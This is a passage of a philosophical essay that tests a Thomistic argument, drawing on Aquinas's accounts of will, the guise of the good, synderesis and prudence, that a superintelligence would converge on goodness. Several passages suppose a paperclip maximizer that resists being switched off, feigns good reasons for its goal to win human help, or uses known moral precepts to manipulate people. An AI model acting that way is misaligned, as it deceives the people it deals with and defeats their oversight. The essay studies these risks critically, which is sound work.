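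Bowlin doubts that this helps. If the intellect determines which object a person wills, it hardly matters whether intellect and will work together or in sequence. He reads Aquinas as an intellectualist about ordinary action and thinks Aquinas concedes very little to voluntarism in his doctrine of exercise. The patient can stop wanting the medicine by turning her mind to something else, but on Bowlin's reading she does so only because she judges that it would be good to stop.

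He illustrates this with a traveller who intends to cross the sea safely. If three ships are equally seaworthy, the traveller picks one arbitrarily. If the traveller judges one of them best, all things considered, then choosing that ship is necessary, given the intention to sail. Bowlin thinks the traveller is still free, because for Aquinas freedom is acting on one's own considered judgement of the good. This is close to the strong reading of premise 5, and later Thomists defended something similar. According to *The Angelic Will*, they held that nobody can prefer a thing here and now without judging it better here and now, and they rejected Duns Scotus and Francisco Suárez's view that the last practical judgement does not always determine the choice.

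Aquinas states the argument for necessity as an objection in *Whether man chooses of necessity or freely*. The objection is that choice follows reason's judgement about what to do, and reason sometimes reaches its judgements by necessity because its premises are necessary. *On Evil* provides material for a reply. Only necessary truths compel the intellect, and whether to take a particular medicine today is a contingent matter.

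Hoffmann and Michon develop that reply by arguing that practical reasoning is always defeasible, meaning that someone can overturn a conclusion by changing or adding a premise. The patient may decide that the medicine is best and then remember that it makes her drowsy and that she has to drive. Since she can always reopen the question, her reasons never make the choice inevitable. Andrews, in *Free Will vs. Free Choice in Aquinas' De Malo*, takes a position between these two. He finds alternative possibilities in the text, arising from the indeterminacy of the intellect and the interplay of reason and passion, but he thinks Aquinas's theory as a whole is compatible with determinism.

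*On Evil* gives the voluntarists less support than they want. Aquinas says there that the will can block whatever would otherwise move it, either by removing the consideration that makes a thing attractive or by considering the contrary. Both methods change what the person has in mind. He doesn't describe a patient who still thinks the medicine is best in every respect but refuses it.

But if the will controls what a person attends to, something has to explain how it uses that control. In *St. Thomas and the Causes of Free Choice*, Dewan discusses David Gallagher's view that a choice is truly free only if the will controls the knowledge behind it, and asks whether this leads to an infinite regress of acts of intellect and will. If every shift of attention needs its own judgement, Bowlin is right that the will depends on judgement throughout. If some shifts do not need one, then at those points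 judgement does not determine what the person wills. On either view, premise 5 gives no guarantee unless the machine also continues to attend to what it knows.

### The necessity Aquinas does claim

Everyone in this dispute can agree that a person who thinks about happiness cannot will its opposite. The same is true of anything the person sees as indispensable to happiness, but not of a particular route to happiness when there are several, and Aquinas says there are many.

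A miser wills happiness by the same necessity as a saint, so this necessity cannot explain why one treats people better than the other. Sparing a village or keeping a promise is a particular good, and a person can consider its drawbacks. A being that knew exactly what human lives were worth would also know what it could do with the land and materials that people use. On Bowlin's reading, a being that has fixed its end and judged one course best necessarily chooses that course, but only as long as it keeps both the end and the judgement.

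A Thomist might bring justice under the exception for whatever is indispensable to happiness. Since Aquinas places complete happiness in God, a being that saw clearly that wronging others would cut it off from God could not will to wrong them while it kept this in view. Hoffmann and Michon note that the blessed have this kind of understanding, because they see God. But Aquinas holds in *On Evil* that the vision of God surpasses the nature of the human intellect, and treats it as something God gives. He does not suggest that anyone could reach it by becoming more intelligent.

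Adam and the fallen angels, the beings in Aquinas's theology who most resemble a superintelligence, are also poor evidence for the strong reading. Adam in Eden had no disordered passions and knew everything that human beings can naturally know, yet he sinned. Bowlin thinks that Aquinas falls back on voluntarism only here, with a will that turns from God for the sake of no other good, though this is partly reconstruction, as Aquinas does not say so directly. Hoffmann, in *Aquinas and Intellectual Determinism*, holds that all the angels acted for reasons, but that nothing fully explains why some acted for an inadequate reason and others for an adequate one.

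Aquinas says that angels, whose intellects are greater than those of human beings, have free choice in a higher degree of perfection, so he does not think that a greater intellect leaves less room for choice. He also says that a will that nothing determines would be a defect in an angel with regard to what is above it, but not with regard to the things beneath it.

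## The guise of the good

Aquinas's patient leaves her medicine on the table because she sees something good in avoiding the bitter taste. Premise 3 generalizes this into a rule that philosophers call the guise of the good, which holds that anyone who wants something wants it because it seems good in some way. The convergence argument needs this rule to show that even a machine's final goal rests on an opinion that better understanding could correct.

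### What the thesis covers

Some philosophers apply the thesis to every desire. Others, including Raz (2008) in *On the Guise of the Good*, apply it only to intentions and to what people do on purpose. In an example that Gary Watson made famous, a squash player who is losing badly feels an urge to smash his racket into his opponent's face, though he sees no value in doing so. The urge is a problem for the thesis about desire, but it is a problem for the thesis about intention only if he gives in to it. The convergence argument needs only the narrower thesis, since the danger lies in what a machine sets out to do.

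Versions also differ over whether the thing wanted must be good or only seem good. Most defenders require only that it seem good to the person who wants it. A few hold that it must have some connection to what is actually good, whether or not the person sees the connection. Francesco Orsi's survey *The Guise of the Good* (2015) gives the example of someone who wants an immoral pleasure because it is immoral. This person still wants a bad instance of a good kind of thing. This version does little for the convergence argument, because a mind could satisfy it without having any opinion about what is good that knowledge might correct.

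"Good" is as broad here as it is in Aquinas, and includes even the lesser of two evils. Tenenbaum (2013), in *Guise of the Good*, points out that psychopaths are therefore not counterexamples to the thesis, since they may pursue what they think is good without caring whether it is morally good. The thesis doesn't imply that people want everything they think is good, though some defenders believe that too. It also doesn't settle what people ultimately want. Aquinas thinks that all of a person's aims serve one last end, but someone could accept premise 3 and hold that people have many unconnected final goals.

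### True and apparent good in Aquinas

Aquinas is among those who require only that the thing willed seem good. In *The Objects of the Will* he cites Aristotle's remark that an end is "a good, or an apparent good".

Orsi (2026), in *Sub Specie Boni, Sub Ratione Boni*, finds this distinction in Aquinas's choice of words. Modern writers often state the thesis with the Latin phrase *sub specie boni*, under the appearance of good. Aquinas uses that phrase only six times, nearly always for something bad that deceptively seems good. He usually writes *sub ratione boni*, under the aspect of good, which occurs 69 times and covers true and false opinions alike. One of his examples is a man who knows that fornication is wrong in general but judges this act of it good for himself now.

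Orsi traces such mistakes to the estimative power, which in human beings works alongside the intellect. The intellect grasps in general terms what it is for something to be suitable, and the estimative power applies this to the particular thing in front of a person. It errs easily, as when someone takes gall for honey because the colours are alike. So a person can have sound general views about the good and still want the wrong thing.

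William of Ockham (1287–1347) rejected the thesis, holding that the will can want something that neither is good nor appears so. Willows (2022) argues that modern philosophers treat the thesis as a claim about intention and moral action, and so overlook its basis in Aristotle and Aquinas, for whom to be good is to be actual. Anyone who rejects that metaphysics needs another reason to believe premise 3, and modern defenders mostly argue from what it takes to make sense of an action.

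### The saucer of mud

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. Asked what for, he replies that he just wants it. Anscombe thinks anyone talking to him would try to find out what seems desirable about the mud. If he answers only that anything can be an object of desire and he happens to want this, then in her view he is talking nonsense. He needs to give a "desirability characterisation", a description that shows what he sees in the thing. Once he has, there is no further point in asking what he wants it for.

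Tenenbaum objects that people want to do things, or want things to happen, and a saucer of mud is neither an action nor an event, so the remark may be odd only because it is incomplete. Other examples avoid this problem. Anscombe also describes someone who spreads all his green books on the roof for no particular reason, and Warren Quinn describes a man who turns on every radio he finds without wanting to hear anything. Quinn's man is a small-scale version of the paperclip maximizer. Quinn thinks this disposition cannot make the man's behaviour reasonable, even from the man's own point of view. Those who disagree can say that the man's desire is strange but possible.

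Tenenbaum uses a more ordinary case in a later handbook entry, *The Guise of the Good*. If someone is pumping water "so that it will go a mile further south", the explanation seems unfinished. If the water is for children who would otherwise have no clean water, the explanation seems complete, and the obvious difference is that it shows what good the person saw in pumping. Tenenbaum also compares action with belief. To believe something is to take it to be true, and a false belief fails by belief's own standard. If to intend something is likewise to take it to be good, then aiming at something worthless fails by action's own standard.

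Raz bases his argument for the thesis on what it is to act on purpose. People who act on purpose know what they are doing, but so does someone who watches himself slip on the ice. When people act on purpose, their beliefs about the action also lead them to do it and guide it to completion. Raz infers that they approve of the action in light of those beliefs. To approve of something is to see value in it, so they must believe the action has some value, even if they think it a bad idea overall.

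Raz tests this on a miner who votes to keep his colliery open, with no hope of success, and says he is voting on principle. The miner might deny that his vote does any good, but he thinks his principles require it, and Raz counts that as seeing value in it. Raz accepts other cases as exceptions. People run a hand through their hair for no reason, and a kleptomaniac may steal a tin of gherkins without seeing any point in it. Raz thinks that kleptomania interferes with a person's normal powers of agency and so does not refute an account of those powers.

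### Satan, smashed crockery and a burning house

Michael Stocker's 1979 paper *Desiring the Bad* began the modern attack on the thesis. Some of his cases concern depressed people who still judge things to be good but no longer want them. These count against the idea that judging something good makes a person want it, which is closer to premise 5 than to premise 3. Other cases concern people who want a thing because it is bad, and these are objections to premise 3 itself.

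Velleman's *The Guise of the Good* (1992) offers an explanation of how such desires are possible. He observes that people who assume something for the sake of argument, or daydream about it, treat it as true in a way, as people who believe it do. Belief differs in that people adjust their beliefs to the evidence to get the truth right. Similarly, a person who wants, wishes or hopes for something treats it as to be brought about. If wanting were the counterpart of belief, it would have to be an attempt to get right what is worth bringing about.

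Velleman thinks desire aims at the attainable. A person can wish for the impossible, and can hope for what already seems to be the case, but can want only what seems possible and not yet achieved. He sees no comparable evidence that desire aims at the good, and on his view, desiring something is no guide to whether it is valuable.

Velleman's best-known example is Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who says "Evil be thou my Good". Anscombe had argued that Satan makes sense only if he sees something good in evil, such as the freedom of a will that refuses to submit. Velleman replies that this would make Satan a lover of liberty and glory, "a rather sappy Satan". He also describes a man in despair after a disappointment, who smashes crockery because it is a worthless thing to do. The man isn't trying to feel better, and he would avoid smashing plates if it seemed like a good idea, even for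 someone in his state.

Tenenbaum answers the first case by pointing out that Satan has no taste for foul food or badly played music. If badness as such attracted him, these should attract him too, so something more specific about moral evil seems to appeal to him. This seems right about Satan, but it does less to explain the man in despair, who is drawn to nothing in particular and for whom any specific attraction would be a reason to stop. A defender could say that smashing things still appears good to him in some way he disowns, but it is hard to see what evidence supports this apart from the thesis itself.

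Kieran Setiya objects without appealing to perversity. He imagines a father who runs from a burning house without warning his family. The father can say, without contradicting himself, that the danger is his reason for fleeing but does nothing to justify him. Setiya concludes that acting for a reason requires people to know what explains their action, but not to regard the action as good.

Tenenbaum replies that a statement can be consistent without being something a person can sincerely think about himself. "It's raining, but I don't believe it" might be true, yet nobody can believe both halves at once. The parallel is doubtful, though, because the father's remark sounds like a confession and the remark about the rain sounds like a mistake. The defender might do better to say that the father did see something good in escaping, namely his own survival, and denies only that it justified leaving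 his family behind.

### Weaker versions of the thesis

In response, many defenders now hold that to want something is for it to appear good to the person, whether or not they believe that it is. They compare desire to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. The line still looks longer to someone who has measured it, and hitting his opponent can likewise look good to the squash player even though he knows that it isn't. This version also makes it easier to say that small children and animals have desires, even though they may lack the concept of goodness.

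Another adjustment treats the thesis as a generalization like "birds lay eggs," which is true even though many birds never lay any. Orsi's survey raises a difficulty. When a particular gull lays no eggs, something about its genes or surroundings explains why. But "rational agent" is not a species, and it is unclear what natural conditions could have failed in Satan's case. Setiya suggests that the tendency to act for reasons one thinks good might instead be a fact about human life, like the tendency to build shelters. That would make premise 3 plausible for human beings and irrelevant to machines.

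These changes make the thesis easier to defend but less useful to the convergence argument. If wanting something involves believing that it is good, someone who learns that it isn't must give up the belief or be inconsistent. If wanting it involves only its appearing good, it may still appear good to them after they learn that it isn't. And if the thesis allows exceptions, a superintelligence might be one.

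### What the maximizer sees in paperclips

Tenenbaum describes a dilemma that critics pose for the thesis in general. If "good" means something specific, such as pleasure or knowledge, the thesis is false, because people pursue other things too. If it means whatever a person aims at, the thesis is true but trivial. Thomas Hobbes accepted something like the trivial version when he wrote that people call good whatever they desire. A similar dilemma arises for the paperclip maximizer.

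If the thesis is formal, seeing something as good is just part of wanting it, whatever the thing may be. On this reading, the maximizer sees paperclips as good, and the thesis rules out no goal. Bostrom could then accept premise 3 without changing anything he says about final goals.

A Thomist can answer that a formal thesis need not be trivial. Belief aims at truth, and this doesn't determine what anyone should believe about the weather, but it does mean that someone who believes it is raining on a dry day is mistaken. Tenenbaum thinks the good can play a similar role in practical reasoning even if no one has settled which things are good. If so, the maximizer could pursue paperclips, but it would be wrong to see them as good, and by premise 4 a greater intellect would be likely to discover this. This is probably the most useful form of premise 3 for the convergence argument, because it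 allows any goal at the start and explains how knowledge could change it.

But it works only if the machine's attitude to paperclips is an attempt to get something right. On Velleman's account of desire, it might not be. Desire, as he describes it, has to track only what is attainable, and a superb planner would do that better than anyone. The machine would treat paperclips as things to be made, and need never consider whether they were worth making. If it did, it could treat the correct answer as one more fact about the world.

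The view that desires are appearances leaves a similar gap. A machine might know that paperclips were worthless and still be drawn to them, just as people who know the lines are equal still see them as unequal. Tenenbaum would add that acting on an appearance one knows to be false is irrational, much like believing something against the evidence. Bostrom could agree, since he allows that a highly intelligent system may be irrational in the same way as Parfit's man, who is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays.

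Suppose instead that the thesis is substantive, and requires an agent to see in its goal some good that others could recognise as one. Then a machine that wants paperclips but sees no such good in them is like the man with the radios. Perhaps neither acts intentionally, and "agent" is the wrong word for both. But the man still leaves every radio on, and the machine would still turn cities into paperclips. The thesis would not make the machine any less able to predict what people will do or to stop them from switching it off.

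This reading still lets the Thomist argue that a machine that pursues paperclips pointlessly has no intellect, because whatever has an intellect has a will, and whatever has a will wants only intelligible goods. But the Thomist must then show that a machine without an intellect could not become powerful enough to threaten us, which is premise 1 again.

Even then, the substantive reading excludes fewer goals than it may seem to. A maximizer that found paperclips beautiful would satisfy it, because beauty is a recognisable good. In his survey, Orsi asks why defenders accept that someone can see an enemy's destruction as good, but hesitate to accept that someone can see good only in getting what he wants. Raz remarks that the thesis fits Hitler and religious fanatics more straightforwardly than it fits a local grocer. A superintelligence that wanted glory, or a perfectly orderly planet, would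 be easier to understand than the paperclip maximizer and might be just as dangerous. The Thomist needs premises 4 to 6 to rule those goals out.

### Whether machines are agents of the right kind

Raz presents the guise of the good as a conceptual truth, so it should hold for anything that acts intentionally, whatever it is made of. His argument for it is harder to extend to machines. A chess program chooses a move because of what it calculates about the move, and a robot corrects its arm until it has picked up the cup. In both cases, something like a belief leads to the action and guides it to the end. Raz takes this to show approval in a human being, but few people would infer that the program approves of its move. Either approval requires more than guidance by beliefs, and the argument has a gap, or even a chess program approves of its moves, and we learn nothing about a machine's values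 from its approval.

Orsi's *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good* discusses a related objection by Williams, who held that it takes an "extra step" to get from wanting something to thinking it good. This step is easy to overlook in human beings, because adults can usually say what they see in the things they want. It is easier to imagine a machine pursuing something without thinking it good. Raz says that animals without concepts act intentionally under radically different conditions, and he leaves them out of his account. If a planner lacks concepts in his sense, his thesis does not apply to it.

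Matthew Boyle and Douglas Lavin defend a version that is closer to Aquinas. As Tenenbaum explains it, a cat hunts mice because hunting is part of being a cat, which is also why hunting is good for the cat. Human beings also pursue the good that belongs to their kind, but they do so through an idea of that good. This account gives a deeper reason to think that human wants involve a view of the good, but it starts from living things, which have a good of their own. Whether a machine has a good of its own depends on whether made things can have ends their makers did not give them.

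On Aquinas's version, a machine would want things through an understanding of what is good only if it had an intellect, and his theology includes beings that have intellects but no bodies. Orsi explains how a particular thing comes to appear suitable to the will by appealing to the estimative power, which belongs to the senses. Orsi allows that wanting something as good might mean something different for angels and for God, but does not say what. The same question would arise for an artificial intellect without human senses.

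Engineers could not settle the matter by asking the machine Anscombe's question, either. A language model trained on human writing can describe something desirable about almost anything, including a saucer of mud. A paperclip maximizer that needed people's help would have reason to do the same for paperclips, whether or not it saw anything good in them.

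## Synderesis and the first principles of natural law

The convergence argument relies on premise 4 to explain how a machine that begins by seeing paperclips as good would be corrected. But the commenter who compared beliefs to a spider's web doubted that reasoning could correct a bad starting point.

Aquinas's answer, at least for human beings, is that everyone starts reasoning about action from the right principles, because everyone has by nature a grasp of the first principles of action, which he calls synderesis. The convergence argument works only if non-human intellects have synderesis too. Premise 6 also depends on the principles of synderesis requiring such an intellect to spare us.

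### A habit that nobody can lose

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Conscience*, most scholars think the word *synderesis* is a corruption of *syneidesis*, the ordinary Greek word for conscience. St Jerome, commenting on Ezekiel's vision of creatures with four faces, matched the man, the lion and the ox with reason, spirit and desire, and the eagle with a "spark of conscience" that survived even in Cain. Medieval manuscripts of Jerome call this spark *synderesis*, and theologians who found both words in his work looked for a difference between them.

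Aquinas discusses synderesis in Question 16 of *De veritate* (his disputed questions on truth) and in Part 1, Question 79 of the *Summa Theologiae*. He argues that it is a habit, not a power, because a power such as reason can incline towards good or evil, whereas synderesis inclines a person only towards good. By a habit he means a settled disposition of a power, like the knowledge of grammar that a person keeps while silent. He compares synderesis to the habit by which people accept that a whole is greater than its part as soon as they know what wholes and parts are. He thinks that reasoning about action, like reasoning about facts, has to start from truths accepted without proof.

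Synderesis is an innate habit, but people can use it to judge that something is good or evil only after they have learned about things through the senses. A young child has the habit without yet being able to use it. Synderesis contains the most general principles of natural law. Aquinas's examples in *De veritate* include that people must obey God and that they must live according to reason.

Aquinas argues that synderesis cannot err because all other moral judgements rest on it, so a mistake there would leave nothing certain. The argument shows what must be true if people have certain moral knowledge, but it won't persuade someone who doubts that such knowledge exists.

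No one can lose synderesis. Aquinas compares it to a light that belongs to the soul because the soul is intellectual. Brain injury can stop a person from using it, and strong passion can stop them from applying it to the choice at hand. But the inclination to good follows from the person's nature, so even the damned keep it. The convergence argument therefore can't treat synderesis as a guarantee of good behaviour.

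Aquinas placed both synderesis and conscience in the intellect. His contemporary, the Franciscan theologian Bonaventure, also placed conscience in the intellect, and understood it as the inborn knowledge of moral principles. But he placed synderesis in the will, as a natural bias towards the moral good. On Bonaventure's account it is at least easier to imagine a being that has the knowledge without the bias.

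### How conscience goes wrong

Conscience, for Aquinas, is the act of applying what one knows to something one has done or might do. The encyclopedia illustrates how it can fail with an example from Philip the Chancellor, a Paris theologian who died in about 1237. Someone reasons that everyone who falsely claims to be the Son of God should be put to death, that this man falsely claims to be the Son of God, and that he should therefore be put to death. Philip attributes the first premise to synderesis, so he takes it to be true. The mistake is in the second premise, and anyone who makes it will think that a wrongful killing is a duty.

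Aquinas explains the killing of the Apostles in the same way. The killers knew that people should worship God, but they wrongly believed that killing the Apostles would please him.

This account of error gives premise 4 some support. If people go wrong because they assume something false, reason badly or give way to passion, then a being with the same first principles, better reasoning and no passions should go wrong less often. But the killers had true principles, and a single false belief was enough to lead them to do great harm. A very powerful agent could do far more harm because of one false belief. Judging well in particular cases also takes prudence, which for Aquinas involves more than knowing principles.

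### The precepts and their exceptions

Aquinas sets out these principles in *The Natural Law*, a question in the second part of the *Summa*. The first principle of all thinking is that one must not affirm and deny the same thing at the same time. The first precept of practical reason, or reason directed to action, is to do and pursue good and to avoid evil.

The first precept of natural law, that good is to be done and pursued and evil avoided, doesn't by itself tell anyone what is good. Aquinas says that people naturally grasp as good whatever human beings are naturally inclined towards, and he sorts these inclinations into three groups. Like all substances, human beings tend to preserve themselves, so natural law includes whatever protects human life. Like other animals, they mate and bring up their young. As rational beings, they are inclined to know the truth about God and to live in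 society, so they should avoid ignorance and not offend the people they have to live with.

Other precepts follow from these. Kwasniewski points out in *William of Ockham and the Metaphysical Roots of Natural Law* that Aquinas derives the rule against killing from the rule against harming anyone.

The precepts become less secure as they become more detailed. Aquinas contrasts them with geometry, where it is true for everyone that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, even though not everyone knows it. A detailed rule of conduct can be unknown to some people and also wrong in some cases. People should normally return what someone has left with them for safekeeping, but not if the owner means to use it against their country. As an example of ignorance, he cites Julius Caesar's report that the Germans once saw nothing wrong with banditry. He concludes that nobody can lose the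 general principles entirely, but that bad arguments and corrupt customs can erase the more specific ones.

Premise 6 depends on a rule against killing human beings, so it matters how people come to know that rule. In a passage that Kwasniewski quotes, Aquinas lists the commandments against killing and stealing among the things that every man's natural reason judges "at once". He contrasts them with respect for the aged, which the wise have to teach, and with the ban on graven images, which only God could teach. This fits Costa's view that a healthy person sees the evil of extermination without an argument. But Aquinas also says that some people do not think theft is a sin, so people can lose even a rule that is obvious to a healthy mind.

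Aquinas also allows an exception for God's commands. He thinks Abraham would have done no injustice by killing his son as God told him to, because God may impose death on anyone. A machine that wrongly believed it had such a command would repeat the mistake of the Apostles' killers.

### Knowing the human good without sharing it

Aquinas's precepts concern what he calls human goods, but he does not limit practical knowledge to humans. In *De veritate* he says that angels know truth without working it out, and that the human soul, at its highest point, shares a little in this way of knowing. Synderesis is the practical part of that share, so non-human intellects have something like it, in a better form. But the practical knowledge he attributes to angels there concerns moving the heavens and serving God, and the precept about raising children would not apply to them.

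Suppose a machine had an intellect and a nature of its own. Like every substance, it would tend to preserve itself, but that would not protect us. It would not mate or have offspring in the human way. Its rational inclinations are more promising, because it might be inclined to know the truth and to live with others. But the precept Aquinas draws from the inclination to live with others is to avoid offending those with whom one has to live, and a superintelligence might not have to live with us.

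Such a machine could still know what is good for human beings better than we do. A good pig farmer knows more than most people about what is good for pigs but still sends them to slaughter. In *A Thomistic Account of Natural Understanding of the Human Good*, Van Dyke distinguishes two ways of understanding the human good. A person can affirm it only as something real, or can also understand it as an end of action. Aquinas makes room for this distinction in the *Summa* when he says it is incidental to a thing grasped by the intellect whether it is directed to action.

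Suppose an intellect knew every precept of natural law as a fact about human beings. It would know that they need to live, bring up children and seek the truth, and that they are harmed when others cheat or kill them. It could explain Aquinas's precepts accurately, but they would guide its choices only when it needed to predict what people would do. If such an intellect is possible, knowing the good better than we do would not make it safe.

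### Whether the precepts come from human nature

Whether it is possible depends partly on how people get from the first precept to the others. Grisez (1965), in *The First Principle of Practical Reason*, describes and rejects the common reading, in which people find the first precept in their conscience as a command and then consult human nature to see what is good. He and the legal philosopher John Finnis developed an alternative that became known as new natural law theory.

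Finnis holds that practical reason has its own starting points. On his view, people see directly that life, knowledge and friendship are worth pursuing, and they come to understand human nature partly through these goods. Paterson, in *Aquinas, Finnis and Non-naturalism*, traces the main reason for this view to David Hume, who objected to arguments that move from what is the case to what ought to be. The fact that my essence directs me toward something does not imply that I ought to pursue it, unless I add that I ought to pursue what my essence directs me toward.

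At first sight, this view is better for the convergence argument. According to *Grisez's Moral Theory*, anyone rational who has experienced the basic goods finds their value compelling. If that applies to rational beings of every kind, a machine could see that friendship is worth having without having a human nature. But it would need some experience of friendship, and it is hard to say what that would be for a machine.

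However, the theory only partly supports the argument. Finnis calls the first principle "not-yet-moral" because people rely on it in all their practical thinking, including when they plan a crime. Morality adds the requirement that choices not unduly close off any of the basic goods. A machine could grasp every self-evident principle and still fail to meet this requirement, as people often do.

The basic goods are also human goods. A machine could pursue knowledge as a good it shares with us, but it could not share in human life. It could only respect human life, and it would need a reason to do so.

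Defenders of the older reading deny that they derive values from bare facts. Anthony Lisska, in *Is Ethical Naturalism Possible in Thomas Aquinas?*, argues that human nature is a set of dispositions, and that developing them is what is good for human beings. For example, human beings are disposed to seek knowledge, and they develop that disposition by coming to know what is true. On this view, to call knowledge good for them is to describe where the disposition leads, so no separate value has to be added to the facts. Feser, who also defends the older reading, thinks the gap between fact and value arises only for people who have already rejected the idea that things have natures with ends of their own.

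If this reply works, it protects the older reading from Hume, but it also ties the precepts to the kind of being that has the dispositions. Lisska says that if human beings had been created or had evolved differently, they would have different rights. He criticizes the political philosopher John Rawls for allowing that someone who chooses, after mature reflection, to spend life counting blades of grass in city squares may be living well. Lisska thinks such a life leaves human capacities undeveloped. But that criticism depends on the grass-counter being human, since a being whose nature was to count blades of grass, or to make paperclips, would be developing its dispositions by doing so.

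The older reading seems to be the better account of Aquinas. Paterson concludes that it is right about him, although he prefers Finnis's view that moral principles do not come from facts about nature. He points out that, for Aquinas, each person has one intellect, which serves both knowledge and action, and the order of the precepts follows the order of the inclinations. Pakaluk (2013), in *Some Observations on Natural Law*, argues that the new theory misunderstands what Aquinas means by a proposition that is "known in itself". Van Dyke asks where Finnis's practical insight gets its content, if not from a grasp of what is already good in reality, and why it should bind anyone.

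On the older reading, a machine with an intellect would presumably still share our inclination to act in accordance with reason. Aquinas says that every human being has this inclination by nature, because the rational soul is what makes someone human. But he also says that reason's task is to direct the other inclinations, and a machine's might be quite different from ours.

### What an artificial intellect would have

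Whether a machine has a nature is part of a general question about artifacts. If it has none, it has no inclinations for precepts to follow, and no synderesis. Some Thomists are drawn to views of this kind. Tabaczek (2024) questions whether categories developed for human dispositions, such as virtue, should apply to artifacts, and Pakaluk (2026), in *Contradictions in Natural and in Artificial Intelligence*, holds that artificial intelligence depends on natural intelligence. On this view, engineers could at best build a machine that stores every precept as a fact about human beings. Aquinas would probably not call it an intellect, because he thinks that the light by which people know first principles belongs to any human soul. The machine would not satisfy premise 1, but it could still use the stored precepts to manipulate us.

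A machine might instead learn morality from human writing without having the habit of synderesis. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) proposes five basic values, including human survival, and finds all five in one passage of Aquinas on human nature. It recommends turning such values into principles and guidelines for training AI models.

Humans learn from others too, so that alone doesn't set a machine apart from us. Even Bonaventure, who thought moral knowledge was partly innate, held that people get the concepts of father and mother from experience before they can see that they should honour their parents. But Aquinas thought humans also have a natural grasp of the principles by which to judge what they learn. Human writing contains the bandits' customs as well as the arguments against them, and a machine without that grasp would need some other way to tell which to follow.

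Training might give a machine an inclination toward the good, and might also make it act on the right precepts, but its good behaviour would then come from its training and not from its understanding. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since different training could have given the machine different aims. The training would also have to do more than teach the precepts, because a machine could learn all of them perfectly and still hold them only as facts about people.

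The convergence argument needs a stronger claim, that every true intellect has synderesis. *De veritate* gives this some support, because Aquinas traces the knowledge of first principles to the soul's being intellectual and finds its higher form in angels. *Against Coercion* (2026) offers a secular parallel by comparing morality to mathematics, where a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial would all reach the same result from a correct proof. It argues that if there are objective moral truths, any genuine moral agent could track them whatever it was made of, and would adopt them whether or not its designers wanted it to. But it also notes that agents can break moral laws, unlike physical ones.

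This still does not rule out a machine intellect that treats our precepts only as facts about us. It could have synderesis, and so hold that it should pursue good and avoid evil, but find its own good in something else. A Thomist can reply that the will is directed to good in general, not only to the agent's own good, so the machine could come to love human life simply because it is good. That seems possible on Aquinas's view, but he also thinks that no particular good compels the will.

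To support premise 6, a Thomist would have to show that wronging a human being goes against the good of every rational nature. In his discussion of natural law, Aquinas gives the rule that one should not harm another as an example of something to which nature inclines us, but he is discussing human nature there.

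## Prudence and rightly ordered desire

Synderesis gives people general principles, but people act in particular cases. Someone who knows that stealing is wrong still has to judge whether to take this money from this person. Aquinas calls the virtue of judging such cases well prudence, and he holds that nobody can have it without good desires. Since people act on judgements about particular cases, this is a problem for premise 4, the claim that a greater intellect knows better what is truly good.

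### Skill and its use

In *Of the Subject of Virtue*, Aquinas distinguishes habits that make people able to do something well from habits that also make them do it. Grammar gives someone the ability to speak correctly, but a grammarian can still make mistakes. Justice also makes people act justly. For this reason, calling someone a good grammarian or a good smith doesn't mean calling them a good person.

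Most of the intellectual virtues resemble grammar in this respect. In *The intellectual virtues*, Aquinas discusses science, the ability to reason from principles to conclusions, and art, which covers every skill of making things. A geometer's proof is equally sound whether the geometer is cheerful or angry, and a craftsman deserves praise for the quality of his work, whatever he wanted when he made it. Whether people use their knowledge, and for what, depends on their will.

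Prudence also belongs to the intellect, but someone with a bad will cannot have it. Aquinas notes that a craftsman who spoils a piece on purpose may be an excellent craftsman, and we think better of his skill than if he had spoiled it by accident, whereas someone who does wrong on purpose is further from prudence than someone who does it by mistake. He explains that art aims at a good product, while prudence aims at acting well. Reasoning about how to act starts from the ends a person wants, as a proof starts from its axioms, so someone who wants the wrong things starts from the wrong premises, however well they reason.

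### How desire affects judgement

In *The difference between moral and intellectual virtues*, Aquinas says that a person reasoning about a particular case must start from general principles, which come from synderesis or the study of ethics, and must also see the right end as good in that case. A strong desire can prevent this by making what the person craves look good at the time, even if it conflicts with their own general judgement. Moral virtues such as temperance correct this by training desire, until judging rightly about ends becomes second nature. Aquinas quotes Aristotle's remark that as a man is, "such does the end seem to him".

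*Treatise on Virtue*, a set of notes on these questions, compares a right will to the natural light by which the intellect sees first principles. The notes conclude that we cannot generally expect people without a right will to see all the facts of a practical situation as people with one do. Some apparently factual disagreements may therefore come from differences of character.

Aquinas's definition of practical truth also involves desire. A theoretical judgement is true if it agrees with the thing it is about, while a practical judgement is true if it agrees with right desire. The standard for practical judgements is different because they concern matters that could turn out otherwise, and no habit of mind could guarantee always being right about those. A prudent patient may choose a treatment that fails, but her judgement was practically true if it agreed with a right desire for health.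 A superb forecaster would predict the outcome correctly more often than she does, but accuracy alone would not make the forecaster's judgements practically true.

### A brilliant swindler

Suppose a man runs a sham investment fund for retired people. He knows finance and law thoroughly. He understands his clients better than an honest adviser would, because he has to know who will respond to flattery and who will ask for documents. He pays early investors with later investors' money. If asked whether stealing is wrong, he would say yes and mean it. But when a widow offers him her savings, he sees money that will keep the fund going for another month.

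Aquinas would say that this man has false prudence, which *Prudence, considered in itself* describes as planning well for an end that only seems good. People call someone "a good robber" in this sense. The forged statements are a separate fault, craftiness, which *Vices opposed to prudence by way of resemblance* defines as devising deceptive means to an end. Aquinas considers craftiness a sin even if the end is good, so a man who ran the same fund to pay for a children's hospital would still be crafty. The swindler may also have some real but limited prudence, for example as a sailor, because bad people can plan well for particular good ends.

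If the swindler were far more intelligent, he would forge better documents, choose his clients more carefully and leave the country before the fund collapsed. The widow's savings would still look like an opportunity to him. For them to look different, he would have to want money less or care more about what he owed her, and those are changes in desire and will. More intelligence might help him change, since he might foresee that the money would not make him happy. But Aquinas rejects Socrates' view that nobody who knows what is right does wrong. He compares reason's rule over desire to the government of free citizens, who can resist.

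Intelligence in Bostrom's sense resembles art, because we judge it by its results and not by what its owner wants. It is even closer to what Aquinas, following Aristotle, calls cleverness, a natural ability that people can use for good or evil. A clever planner who uses deception is crafty. Prudence differs from art, cleverness and craftiness because nobody can use it for a bad end. So Aquinas accepted something like the orthogonality thesis about cleverness, at least in human beings, although he thought that all people ultimately want happiness.

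### The circle between prudence and virtue

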